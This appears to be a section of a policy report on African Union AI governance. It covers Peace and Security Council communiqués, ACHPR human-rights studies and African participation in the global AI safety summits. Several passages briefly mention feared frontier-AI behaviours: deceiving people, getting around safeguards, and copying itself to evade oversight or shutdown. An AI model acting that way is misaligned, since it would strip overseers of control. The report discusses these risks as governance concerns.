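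The Council's list of dangers is longer than in 2024 and includes cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and the "potential weaponization of AI". In the same paragraph, the Council noted Africa's shortage of electricity, computing power, data and expertise, and called for more effort to build capacity. It evidently thinks Africa will be better able to defend itself with more AI of its own. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders need skilled people and good tools. It is much less plausible for weapons, since more capacity could also lead to more armies and armed groups having autonomous drones.

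*From Optimism to AI Realism*, an Amani Africa analysis by Dersso and Habu (2026), describes the April meeting as the start of a shift in the Council's thinking from enthusiasm to realism. This is right about the Council's view of the AI industry, as the Council now clearly recognises how dependent Africa is. On the use of AI in war, the Council arguably asked for less than before. It did not repeat its request for rules on military AI or mention the separate common position on humanitarian law. Dersso and Habu wanted the Council to examine autonomous weapons, drone warfare and algorithmic targeting more closely.

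In its communiqué, the Council asked the Commission and the advisory group to monitor AI and submit periodic reports on "emerging risks", with recommendations on regulation. This request could prove useful because it is broad enough to cover the most capable systems and the chance of losing control of them, neither of which the Council mentioned. Whether ministers hear about these risks will depend on what the advisers choose to report.

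### The advisory group

The advisory group has five members, one for each of the AU's regions. The African Union's newsletter *Peace Dividends* (2025) lists them as Arielle Kitio Tsamo (Central), Kennedy Javuru (East), Ahmed Abdel Fattah (North), Ntando Sipho Tembo (South) and Samson Itodo (West). Itodo, who chairs the group, and Javuru had spoken at the Council's first meeting on AI. UN technology officials, a Cairo peacekeeping centre and a network of African think tanks joined the advisory group at its first meeting.

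The advisory group's remit is very wide for five people. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group is supposed to assess how AI affects peace, security and governance, support the use of AI in peacebuilding, elections and early warning, and advise on military ethics and misinformation. Members serve four-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and the Council's secretariat supports them. This arrangement gives them direct access to the Council but also makes them depend on the institution they advise for practical help.

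The group was to report every six months under the 2024 communiqué. In April 2026 the Council welcomed the group's efforts and noted progress on a policy brief, but did not mention any six-monthly report. The group may have reported privately, but the newer request for "periodic" reports makes it easier for it to report late.

### Where the common position stands

The broader of the two common positions, meant to cover peace, security, democracy and development, has been in preparation since June 2024. The Council wanted it in time to influence the UN's Summit of the Future that September. The Council asked for it again in March 2025, and the advisory group discussed the text in Nairobi that December.

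On 9 March 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council held a meeting on women's leadership and technology-facilitated violence. Women leaders face online harassment and disinformation that can drive them out of public life. The Council told the advisory group to make sure the position dealt with these issues. In April it asked the Commission to finish the position and the accompanying study and submit them to the Council for consideration.

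There has been no public sign of a finished text since then, though the AU has continued to discuss AI and security. Whitehead (2026), in *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women*, reported on 1 November that the AU wanted countries to include AI-driven threats in their national plans on women, peace and security. Four days later the Council opened a retreat with its European Union counterpart in Addis Ababa, with AI governance as one of four priorities, according to allAfrica (2026). The report does not mention the common position. The AU may be circulating a draft, but the governments that met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue apparently had no agreed text from this process to defend.

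The breadth of the subject is probably one cause of the delay. A position on peace, security, democracy and development has to cover almost everything governments do with AI, and much of that overlaps with the Continental AI Strategy and the African Digital Compact. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) warned that the AU's work on AI was already raising concerns about coherence, and urged the Commission to build on existing policies.

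Delays like this one, of two and a half years, are also common at the AU. The Council first asked for a study of climate change and security in May 2018. It asked for faster work in 2021, twice in 2022 and again in 2023, and in March 2025 it was still waiting. But the AU did complete its common position on international law in cyberspace, so the Council can get an agreed text on a technical subject when the question is narrow enough. The separate position on AI and humanitarian law covers a similarly narrow question and might have been the easier one to finish, but the Council did not mention it in April 2026.

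### AI in African conflicts

There is less public evidence of AI use in African wars than the speeches suggest. The best-known case is from Libya, where forces allied with the Tripoli government attacked retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In 2021, UN investigators reported that operators could program such weapons to attack without a data link to a human. They did not establish that a drone had chosen a human target by itself or killed anyone in that mode.

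Investigators can identify the drone that struck a convoy from its wreckage, but they can seldom tell from wreckage whether a person or a program picked the target. For that, they would need the operator's records or the drone's own data. A rule on meaningful human control would therefore be difficult to enforce in an African war unless it also required armies to keep records and disclose them.

Amani Africa gave two other examples before the Council's 2025 meeting: the jamming of satellite navigation in eastern Congo, which affected flights, and armed drones flown by Islamic State's West African branch. Neither necessarily involves AI. Jamming is radio interference, and a person can fly an armed drone by remote control, as fighters have done in most known drone attacks on the continent. But together they help explain why autonomy appeals to armies and armed groups. A jammer can cut the link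 between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can find its own target is harder to stop.

AI-made propaganda is easier to document. During Sudan's civil war in 2023, an anonymous TikTok account used AI to imitate the voice of former president Omar al-Bashir and attracted hundreds of thousands of views. Youssouf told the Council that terrorist groups were already using AI for malicious purposes and that deepfake videos could spread propaganda or impersonate politicians, but he gave no specific cases. In April 2026, Morocco proposed African systems for monitoring and rapidly responding to information manipulation, and ways of working with digital platforms, according to APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*, but the communiqué includes no rapid-response system.

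### Early warning and surveillance

The Council's founding protocol created the Continental Early Warning System to anticipate conflicts. Its analysts and Situation Room staff in Addis Ababa follow events across the continent and alert the AU's decision-makers. In April 2026 the Council asked the Commission to bring AI into this work "progressively", to help collect and analyse data, map risks, build scenarios and predict crises.

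Youssouf said AI can search social media, satellite images and economic figures for signs of rising tension, hate speech or extremist recruitment, so that the authorities can step in before violence begins. Mali has already worked with a partnership that uses AI to predict conflicts over scarce water, and South Africa has used a system that detects gunfire, according to Amani Africa.

How well this would work across the whole continent is uncertain. Fewer than half of Africans were online in 2023, so a system that relies on social media will collect more information about a city than about a remote border district where herders and farmers are close to fighting. It may also misread posts in languages for which it has little data. The conceptual framework for the Continental AI Strategy also recognises that inaccurate predictions could make conflicts worse. A government that expects an attack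 from a particular community may send soldiers there and provoke the violence it feared.

Better predictions would also not solve the AU's older problem of getting governments to act on warnings. Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for peace and security, said of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda that "there were early warning signals we failed to act on". AI can make warnings earlier and more precise, but member states would still have to agree to intervene, sometimes against the wishes of the government concerned.

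The tools that find an extremist network can also find the organisers of a protest. In both cases the software looks for accounts that share messages, people who meet and language that is becoming angrier, and a government decides which of them count as a threat. The Council has said little about this danger, perhaps because its members are governments. In 2025 it was worried about misuse by non-state actors, and in 2026 it listed "privacy violations" without saying who might commit them. Dersso and Habu were more direct, asking the Council to address biometric surveillance, facial recognition and "digital authoritarian tools".

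At the end of April 2026, the Council and the African Peer Review Mechanism, through which governments assess one another's performance, agreed to strengthen early warning. Their *Joint Burayu Declaration On Five Years of Engagement* (2026) includes a plan for a common way of measuring threats, which the Commission would design with the AU's counter-terrorism centre and bodies representing Africa's police and intelligence services. The declaration does not mention AI, but if the Commission later adds AI tools to this system, intelligence services could help define the threats that the software looks for. Keeping data inside Africa, as the Council recommends, would protect people from foreign companies but not from their own governments. A large store of shared data would also attract hackers, who have disrupted the AU's systems before.

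The only safeguards the Council attached to early warning in 2026 were "due consideration to ethical governance and capacity constraints". Elsewhere in the communiqué, it called for transparency, accountability and respect for international law in all uses of AI. These principles are sound, but none specifies which data analysts should not use. Humanitarian law, which the Council singled out, applies only in armed conflict, whereas early warning is meant to work before a conflict starts. The Council had referred twice to human rights law or norms in 2024, but its 2026 communiqué does not mention human rights by name.

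The AU could adopt more practical safeguards, such as limiting its system to patterns across districts and leaving out named individuals, deleting personal data after a fixed period, forbidding analysts to pass names to the police, and letting outsiders audit the results. In its communiqués of 2024 and 2026, the Council came closest to asking for such limits in 2024, when it requested that the Commission provide guidance on data protection and transparency.

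## The view that human and peoples' rights should set the limits

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) wants the rights in the African Charter, some of which belong to whole peoples, to limit what governments and companies may do with AI. The ACHPR monitors the Charter, a treaty that every AU member except Morocco has ratified. Many African civil society groups agree with the ACHPR, and several also want new treaties. The Peace and Security Council's 2026 communiqué on AI, by contrast, did not mention human rights by name.

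### Resolution 473

The ACHPR adopted its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), or Resolution 473, more than three years before the AU had an AI strategy. In it, the commissioners called on states to make AI compatible with the Charter, adapt imported systems to African needs and ensure that people can understand automated decisions that affect them. They also asked the AU to develop a regional regulatory framework and promised a study of AI and human rights that would lead to further guidelines.

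In 2015 the ACHPR called for meaningful human control over machines that select human targets or use force. In 2021 it extended this to all AI with "far reaching consequences for humans" and proposed making such control a human rights principle. Under that principle, a judge who uses software to help decide on bail would have to exercise real judgement over the decision, as a soldier would over a strike. Neither the ACHPR nor, later, the Peace and Security Council said how much judgement is enough.

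The commissioners have built later work on the resolution, including the submission on military AI that the ACHPR sent to the UN in 2025.

### The study and its recommendations

Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* dates the study's first workshop to 2023 and an expert review to May 2024. *Have your say*, from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, names the two commissioners who led the work as Solomon Ayele Dersso, who also directs Amani Africa, and Ourveena Topsy-Sonoo. They released a draft for comment in April 2025, after a consultation in Kigali that the ACHPR (2024) scheduled for 30 September and 1 October.

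The ACHPR's draft *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) covers rights ranging from a fair trial to health and education. The commissioners concluded that existing law applies to AI but leaves gaps, because Africa has few laws written specifically for AI. They proposed to fill these gaps in steps, starting with separate declarations on civilian and military AI, followed by a model law that parliaments could adapt, and finally a binding African framework convention on AI and human rights.

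A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. The UN climate convention of 1992 works this way, with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement added afterwards. The ACHPR favours this form because AI changes quickly. States could agree on principles such as accountability now, and add rules on surveillance once they understand it better. But they could sign the general text and then refuse any later agreement that would burden them.

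The commissioners described at length how such a treaty could work, but wrote much less about what it would add to the Charter's requirements. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL, 2025) announced in June 2025 that it and four members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa had sent comments on the draft.

The commissioners do not seem to have adopted the study since. The ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 85th Ordinary Session* (2025) does not list it among the documents they adopted in October 2025, and they did not adopt it at their sessions in March, May or July 2026. In May they did adopt a study of climate change and human rights, according to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026).

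Narrower texts are making more progress. In March the ACHPR reviewed guidelines on access to data, according to its *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026). It opened them to public comment in April, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Commission Calls for Public Input into Draft Instrument* (2026). In July it reviewed draft guidelines on information integrity and the responsibilities of technology companies, according to its *Final Communiqué of the 88th Ordinary Session* (2026).

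The ACHPR met again in Dakar in October. At the session, Senegal's justice minister, Moussa Sarr, called for work on adapting rights protection to AI and social media, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). APAnews's *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026) reported that the session closed on 21 October. It is unclear whether the commissioners dealt with the study, so their fullest statement on AI may still be a draft almost six years after Resolution 473.

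### What peoples' rights add

Human rights treaties mostly protect individuals, but Articles 19 to 24 of the African Charter also give peoples, as groups, rights to equality, self-determination, control of their wealth and natural resources, development, peace and a satisfactory environment. In the draft study, the ACHPR applied these articles to "data colonialism", in which powerful companies, mostly foreign, exploit Africans' data for their own gain. Article 19 prohibits one people from dominating another. Article 21 requires states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, particularly by international monopolies.

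Language data is a useful test of this view. Suppose a company buys thousands of hours of local radio and recorded folk tales in a language with 200,000 speakers, removes the names and trains a speech system that it sells to banks. Data protection law usually covers only data that can identify someone, so the speakers may have no claim once the recordings are anonymous. Copyright may help the radio station, which sold the recordings willingly, but nobody owns a folk tale that is centuries old. No single speaker has lost much, but the community has supplied the material for a product and has no say in how the company uses that material.

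The community could make a claim as a people under the Charter. It could argue that the recordings are part of the wealth that Article 21 allows a people to dispose of freely, and that Article 22, on development, entitles it to a share of the benefits. Its representatives might demand a licence fee, free use of the system in local clinics and the exclusion of sacred stories, or they might refuse altogether. The state would have to give them the legal power to bargain.

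The ACHPR has accepted a similar claim over land. Kenya had evicted the Endorois from the area around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve. In a decision made public in 2010, the commissioners treated the Endorois as a people, found that Kenya had violated their rights to natural resources and development, and recommended that the government return the land and pay compensation.

Data fits Article 21 less easily than land does. The Endorois lost their pasture, but copying a recording leaves the original in place, so a community would have to show that it had lost control or income. It would also have to decide who represents it. A council of elders may not represent women or speakers who have moved to the city. Swahili is spoken in many countries and hardly belongs to one people.

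The draft study adds to the difficulty because it does not consistently distinguish peoples from states. In one passage, the ACHPR interpreted self-determination to mean that African nations should "retain control over the design, deployment, and governance of AI technologies". On that reading, a government could sell the recordings abroad, keep the fee and claim to have exercised the community's right. The ACHPR came closer to the community's position in August 2025, when it linked AI to the self-determination of Indigenous communities.

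Winning a case might not help a community much either. It would normally have to try its national courts first, and could then complain to the ACHPR only about the state. In the draft, the commissioners argued that the Charter's duties on individuals can bind companies too, but the ACHPR has no procedure for complaints against a company. Its decisions are also hard to enforce, and many governments neglect even their basic obligation to report to it. By the ACHPR's count in May 2026, only seven of the 54 states party to the Charter were up to date with their reports, and eighteen had more than three overdue. National courts can issue binding orders, so a community's best chance would be a domestic law that recognised its claim.

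### The proposals for the Global Dialogue

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, sent its proposals through the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which it runs. The Observatory asked for red lines (uses or behaviours of AI that would be prohibited everywhere) based on human rights. It would prefer states to set them in a worldwide convention on AI and human and peoples' rights. It did not list any red lines, and it admitted that such protections would be hard to achieve in the present geopolitical climate.

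Outside the red lines, the Observatory preferred flexible policies to detailed rules, so that African governments could adapt them to their own economies. This makes sense, since a few firm prohibitions leave room for policies to vary elsewhere. But the Observatory also wanted the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards, and did not explain which matters those standards would cover and which would be left to governments.

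Its most practical proposals were a global system of redress, because AI harms cross borders, and procedures for withdrawing AI tools that fail to respect rights. It cited a South African inquiry into alleged racial discrimination by medical schemes (health insurers) to argue that rules aimed mainly at governments do not address the power of companies. The Observatory had consulted academics, South Africa's human rights commission, Uganda's data protection office and a Meta employee, among others. That mix may explain its fairly cooperative tone towards business.

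In July, CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation working in East and southern Africa, published a much angrier statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes both as networks of civil society groups from across the developing world, so the statement is not specifically African. The two networks declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and called for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI systems that put people's rights at serious risk. Their examples include spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons that rely on AI, and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features.

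The networks also want states to adopt a UN treaty on transnational corporations, which governments have been discussing since 2014, and to make sure it covers AI supply chains. Such a treaty could help with the African Charter's main weakness, which is that it provides no direct way to hold a company to account. In the statement CIPESA carried, the networks also called for "collective privacy" and for communities' right to steward the use of their data. Collective privacy would protect a group that data can expose even when it identifies no individual. A community like the one in the language example would benefit from both.

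A single government could act on the moratorium more easily than on any of the other proposals, because it could put the examples into national law without waiting for a treaty. But several African governments already buy facial recognition or spyware, and they would have to give up tools they value.

### Disagreements over data and surveillance

Rights advocates and the AU Commission both want Africans to gain more from AI, and both object to foreign companies exploiting Africans' data. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) reads the Continental AI Strategy as part of a wider framework that includes the ACHPR's declaration on freedom of expression. The advocates and the Commission disagree more about what a government may do with data once it controls it.

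Data localisation, the requirement to store data inside a country, shows the difference. It can bring work to local data centres and make it easier for courts to act against a foreign company. It can also put messages, health records and location data within reach of the local police. In the draft study, the ACHPR warned that AI surveillance threatens the privacy and safety of sexual minorities where the law does not protect them. A gay man in such a country might be safer with his data on a server abroad. Rights advocates therefore care less about where data is stored than about who can access it and whether a court has to approve. They may still support sovereignty. The networks behind the July statement wanted both "development sovereignty" over data flows and strong protection for personal data.

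The ACHPR has not been entirely consistent on surveillance. The commissioners warned about mass surveillance early in the draft but later praised AI for monitoring borders and detecting terrorist activity. The Charter also makes it awkward for them to object to surveillance. It has no article on privacy, so they have to derive that right from other articles, and it gives individuals duties towards collective security and "positive African cultural values". A government could cite those duties to defend the surveillance that activists oppose.

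### Which harms come first

Researchers who work on extreme risk tend to ask how many people a failure could kill and whether society could recover, while rights advocates usually start with the people AI is already harming or excluding. The Observatory's urgent concerns included deepfakes in elections, misinformation and AI-aided violence against women. It defined safe AI partly in terms of social resilience, with crisis services prepared for the harm AI might cause.

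The two groups would also draw red lines in different places. The southern networks want to stop particular uses, such as social scoring. Safety researchers often also want limits on a model's abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or copying itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. A model with these abilities may not have harmed anyone yet, but rights complaints generally begin after someone has suffered harm, which would be too late in an engineered pandemic.

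The Charter does not require governments to put present harms first. It protects life and the right of peoples to peace, and deliberately causing a pandemic would violate both. The principle of human control in Resolution 473 could also apply to an AI system that nobody can stop. The networks call for precaution, which means acting before the evidence of harm is complete, and many safety researchers reason in a similar way.

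The disagreement is therefore largely about attention and money. A regulator with ten staff has good reason to audit its government's welfare software before it studies frontier models, because it can order changes to the software. But some African researchers argue that frontier safety needs attention now.

### Whether strict rules would slow adoption

Sarr told the ACHPR in Dakar that Africans should see human rights as an extension of their values and not as constraints, Ndongo (2026) reported in *Droits humains : le Sénégal réclame une adaptation*. Companies that have to follow the rules may still find them constraining. A large foreign firm can easily pay for an impact assessment, while a start-up in Kigali may spend months of salary on one. Patients could also die if a clinic without a radiologist has to wait for permission to use software that reads chest X-rays. Speakers of a language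 could lose out too, because a company that needs years to obtain their consent may leave the language out of its products.

Rights advocates acknowledge that AI can be useful. In the draft study, the ACHPR welcomed AI's potential to improve diagnosis in remote areas. In *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025), the Media Institute of Southern Africa called for data protection rules and a higher priority for AI in economic planning.

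The ACHPR answers that gaps in the rules can also hinder adoption. A hospital may hesitate to buy a diagnostic tool if nobody knows who would pay for a mistake. The Observatory complained that promising African projects rarely get past the pilot stage, and that many innovators lack "sandboxes", where they can test a product under a regulator's supervision. Skipping safeguards can also cause delays. In 2021 Kenya's High Court stopped the rollout of a digital identity card because officials had not first assessed the risks to personal data. The card did not depend on AI, but a government that buys an AI system without the required checks also risks having a court stop its rollout.

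This answer is most convincing for prohibitions, since a ban on spyware does not burden a farming app. It is less convincing for broad duties such as impact assessments and community consent, and neither side has offered good African figures on what these would cost. Governments could reduce the burden by matching the duty to the consequences, requiring a full assessment for software that helps decide on bail or welfare payments and a short form for a chatbot that answers questions about maize.

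## What African Union documents say about extreme risk

AU bodies have written a good deal about disinformation, cyberattacks and military AI, but very little about the most capable AI models as a danger in themselves. The Continental AI Strategy refers only once to existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Neither the strategy nor the Peace and Security Council's communiqué of April 2026 mentions loss of control, biological weapons, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) or AI safety institutes. The governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have gone much further at international summits, where they have signed statements about biological misuse and about AI systems that evade human oversight.

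### The reference to existential risk

The AU Commission's one reference to extreme risk is on page 58 of the African Union Strategy, in a chapter about international cooperation. The Commission recommended that it lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It did not define these risks, and "planetary" could equally mean climate damage or an AI system that nobody can stop. The actions that follow mostly concern attending and preparing for these debates. They include a coordination mechanism under the Commission, workshops to agree on common positions, training for diplomats and a portal listing AI events. Carrying out all of them might still not produce an African view of the risk.

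Elsewhere the Commission used wording broad enough to cover frontier AI. In the opening call for action of the African Union Strategy, it asked member states to write rules for the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems". It also wanted African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI. The word "frontier" appears only in a footnote, in a link to a British government paper.

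The proposed regional ethics board would act before research groups build a large system, whereas safety institutes in other countries mostly test existing models. Whether a system needed the board's approval would depend on its likely effect on African societies, but the Commission did not say if a dangerous ability alone would be enough to require approval.

### How the Commission classifies risks

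The Strategy's main list of risks, on pages 25 and 26, has four classes. Environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste and data centres' use of fresh water for cooling. System-level risks are bias and breaches of privacy. The structural class covers gender inequality, job losses, the AI divide and intellectual property. The last class, risks to African values, covers disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

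These four classes show what AI might damage, but not how badly. A forged video that loses a candidate a few votes and one that starts a civil war would both fall under the African values class. The list would therefore be little help to a ministry deciding which one or two programmes to fund. It also omits cyberattacks and weapons, which appear almost thirty pages later in the chapter on safety and security.

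The Strategy's definition of AI also largely excludes loss of control. It describes systems that make decisions to achieve "a set of objectives identified by humans", whereas people who worry about loss of control have in mind a system that has come to pursue other objectives. The Commission probably did not intend to exclude that case, since many official definitions once used similar language. The OECD removed the words "human-defined" from its own definition in November 2023, partly because AI systems can also have implicit objectives.

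### What the Commission means by safety

The Commission wrote on page 53 that AI is safe and secure when unauthorised people cannot get into a system, data does not leak, and someone quickly finds and contains any breach. This is a reasonable definition of computer security, but a model could meet it and still explain to an authorised user how to grow a pathogen. It could also meet the definition while acting on an aim its developers never intended.

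The Commission then listed three groups of threats from generative AI: digital threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images; threats to politics from synthetic media; and physical threats as AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems. It took this list from a paper that the British government published in October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit. In that paper, the government also warned that generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It discussed loss of control in a longer paper published alongside the first. The Commission left out both these weapons and loss of control. The Strategy mentions pandemics only among the global crises that AI might help to solve.

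In the gravest scenario the Commission described, two neighbouring states both use AI to predict attacks. One state's system wrongly forecasts an invasion, so its government moves troops to the border. The other state's system detects the troops and raises its estimate of the danger, so that government sends troops too. The Commission called this a "feedback loop", and it could lead to a war that kills many people without anyone having misused AI. It differs from loss of control as safety researchers use the term, because both governments could stop at any point by ignoring their systems.

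To deal with these threats, the Commission proposed a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which would study risks to Africa's digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. A power company in Zambia might learn a lot from the centre about protecting its control systems, but the centre's proposed tasks do not include finding out what a new model can do. Staff at safety institutes like those in Britain and Japan do this by testing powerful models, sometimes before release.

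Other measures include an annual conference on AI safety and security, an expert group on peace and security, and stronger national cyber defences. The Commission also wanted public registers of the AI systems used in member states, with details of any incidents. Its closest proposal to testing for dangerous abilities was to reward citizens who find bias and "high-risk issues", for example through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This could be a cheap way to find faults in a country with few AI specialists. It works best on systems the public can access, and it would be a poor way to learn whether a model can help make a weapon, because a successful test would give a citizen the instructions.

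### What changed after the draft of May 2024

The African Union draft of May 2024 gave existential risk a more prominent place in Africa's diplomacy than the final version did. The draft proposed an "African Alliance on AI", a political bloc of member states and regional communities, to represent the continent in "debates and decision-making" on AI governance and existential risk. The final version gave this role to the Commission and dropped the word "decision-making". Governments may have wanted to avoid paying for another organisation. But the change gave the subject to a secretariat with many other duties, and a bloc of high-level political representatives might have found it easier to take a position.

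The draft also had an annex that distinguished narrow AI, built for particular tasks, from "strong" AI, which could do everything a human mind can. The annex classed autonomous lethal weapons as narrow AI and stated that strong AI "does not yet exist". The final Strategy omits the distinction, so it gives ministers no view on whether AI might one day match people at most tasks, or on what would follow if it did.

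The biggest cut from the draft was a recommendation to regulate AI surveillance technologies effectively, especially those that hinder human rights defenders. The final text still lists "illegal surveillance" as a threat, and it adds a recommendation on child online safety in the same part of the chapter. It also omits a planned knowledge base on AI safety and security.

The final version of the Strategy adds a call for rules on advanced and complex systems and a passage linking AI to the AU's common position on international law in cyberspace, so not every change weakened the text. The earlier version contained very little about extreme risk, and the revisions do not suggest that anyone set out to remove it.

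### The texts compared

The table compares the two versions of the Strategy with the Council's latest communiqué on AI. "Implied" means the text does not name the risk, but its wording is broad enough to cover it.

| Kind of risk | Draft Strategy, May 2024 | Adopted Strategy, July 2024 | Council communiqué, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential or catastrophic risk | Named (section 2.4.6.3) | Named (p. 58) | Absent |
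| Frontier or advanced AI | Implied: "strong AI" (annex) | Implied (call for action; section 2.4.1) | Implied (para. 19) |
| Loss of control | Implied (section 1.2) | Implied (section 1.2) | Implied (para. 9) |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Absent from the risk chapters (sections 1.4.2 and 2.4.4) | Absent | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Named (section 2.4.4.2) | Named (p. 53) | Named (preamble; para. 12) |
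| Military AI | Named (section 2.4.4.2) | Named (p. 54) | Named (para. 12) |
| Disinformation | Named (sections 1.4.2 and 2.4.4.2) | Named (pp. 26 and 53) | Named (preamble; para. 12) |

The entries for loss of control interpret the documents generously. Both versions of the Strategy are included only because they summarize Resolution 473, including its call for human control over AI. The AU Peace and Security Council's communiqué mentions "meaningful human control" in the same sentence as international humanitarian law, so the Council was most likely thinking of weapons.

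In paragraph 19, the Council requested periodic reports on emerging risks, which the advisory group could use to cover dangerous capabilities without a new mandate. The 2024 and 2025 communiqués were mainly about more immediate threats, such as false information and misuse by armed groups.

AUDA-NEPAD uses the word "risk" differently. Its 2025 roadmap planned risk assessments focused on gaps in regulation, shortages of computing power and data storage, and a lack of skilled people. The last two are reasons AI might fail to spread. The agency also named bias, data misuse and algorithmic discrimination as dangers, and proposed certifying AI systems before deployment to show that their developers follow ethical principles. It described audits for fairness and for whether people can understand a system's decisions, though the same procedure could include a test for dangerous capabilities.

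The Commission's leaders have mostly raised the same concerns in public. Amani Abou-Zeid, who oversaw the Strategy as commissioner for infrastructure and energy, mentioned "rights infringements and misuse" in an African Union statement about it. Mahamoud Ali Youssouf gave the Council a stronger warning in March 2025 that included autonomous weapons, but he also described what people might do with AI.

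### What African governments signed at the AI summits

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in Britain on 1 November 2023. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The AU did not sign, although participants mentioned its work on a continental strategy, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

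The declaration is not binding. Its signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances, including tools for safety testing. They also supported a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each have a representative on its advisory panel. According to the UK Government, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but they disagreed about which of AI's many risks should come first. Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI development work with African institutions, so the frontier safety summit also offered African governments some help with access to AI.

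On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for governments to test new models before release. No African government belonged to that group. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted a leaders' declaration, again without any African signatory.

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 27 countries that, along with the EU, supported the separate ministerial statement in Seoul. It is the most explicit text on extreme risk that African governments have signed at these summits. The ministers recognised that frontier AI might help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also described systems that could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves. They agreed to work towards common thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. A few weeks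 later, the AU's communications ministers approved the Continental AI Strategy, which doesn't mention these risks or thresholds.

African participation grew at the Paris summit in February 2025. The signatories of its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI included Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and, for the first time, the AU Commission. The statement is mainly about access, sustainability, jobs and trust. On frontier AI, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no substantive ones. The Commission has therefore endorsed a sentence commending earlier safety work, but not the more detailed texts in which governments described the dangers. Its signature does not commit the AU's member states.

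More than 80 countries, including African countries, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It is also voluntary, and deals mostly with spreading AI's benefits through access, skills and scientific research. The part on secure and trusted AI relies heavily on voluntary measures by industry and has nothing as specific as the Seoul passages on biological weapons or evading oversight. African governments have joined the summit process in larger numbers as its declarations have become less concerned with frontier risk. The declarations changed largely because France and India, as hosts, both wanted a broader agenda than Britain's.

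### Three explanations for the gaps

The simplest explanation is that AU officials had other priorities. More than half of the Strategy's action areas concern AI's benefits or the capabilities needed to obtain them, and AUDA-NEPAD counts a shortage of computing power as a risk. The best evidence is the Commission's use of the British paper, which also covered biological weapons. The Commission drew on the paper's list of risks and kept the parts about fraud, fake media and infrastructure. These choices make sense for a strategy whose readers run ministries of communications, but they do not explain why the Commission mentioned existential risk at all. It may have wanted to secure a place in discussions of it.

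A lack of capacity also played a part, by the Commission's own account. It wrote that African experts cannot follow some technical discussions because they know too little about AI, that travel to meetings is expensive and that AU staff need training before they can carry out the Strategy. It called African investment in AI research "insignificant" and thought the effect of AI on African peace and security needed much more study. The drafters also had only a few months. With so few specialists, the AU was unlikely to produce a serious programme for testing frontier models.

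But drafters don't need a laboratory to mention biological misuse. Officials from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had agreed to several sentences on the subject in summit texts by the time the ministers approved the Strategy. The summit hosts had prepared those texts, however, and the officials who agreed to them were not necessarily the people who dealt with the AU. What one ministry in Nairobi or Kigali knows may never reach the office drafting a continental policy in Addis Ababa. Limited capacity therefore explains the lack of detailed measures better than it explains the lack of any mention of the risk.

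There is much less evidence that AU bodies doubt the risk. The draft said that strong AI did not exist in 2024, but it still called for a political bloc to take part in debates on existential risk. The word "future" in the final Strategy may suggest that the Commission thought the danger was distant. That could be a reason to give it less attention, but it doesn't mean the Commission thought the danger wasn't real. Neither the Strategy nor the 2026 communiqué argues that extreme risks are exaggerated. Kenya has also become a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, which suggests that its government does not consider the subject a distraction.

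The African Union's priorities are the best explanation for what the Strategy leaves out, and limited capacity probably explains much of the rest. Both explanations are more convincing for 2024 than for 2026. When the Commission wrote the Strategy, AI models were much weaker, and many governments outside Africa had also written little about loss of control. By April 2026, Bengio's scientific report had been available for more than a year, and a frontier model was finding software flaws that people had missed for decades. The Council still addressed only cybercrime, disinformation and weaponisation. The Commission can update the Strategy in its 2027 review.

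## Whether frontier AI safety should be an African priority now

Several groups of African researchers want governments to prepare now for the most serious risks of advanced AI, although nobody in Africa builds such systems. They argue that an AI-aided attack or a failing system could do more damage where hospitals and power grids have little spare capacity, and that testers in California or London may not foresee this damage. Sceptics think that governments short of doctors and electricity have better uses for their few AI specialists.

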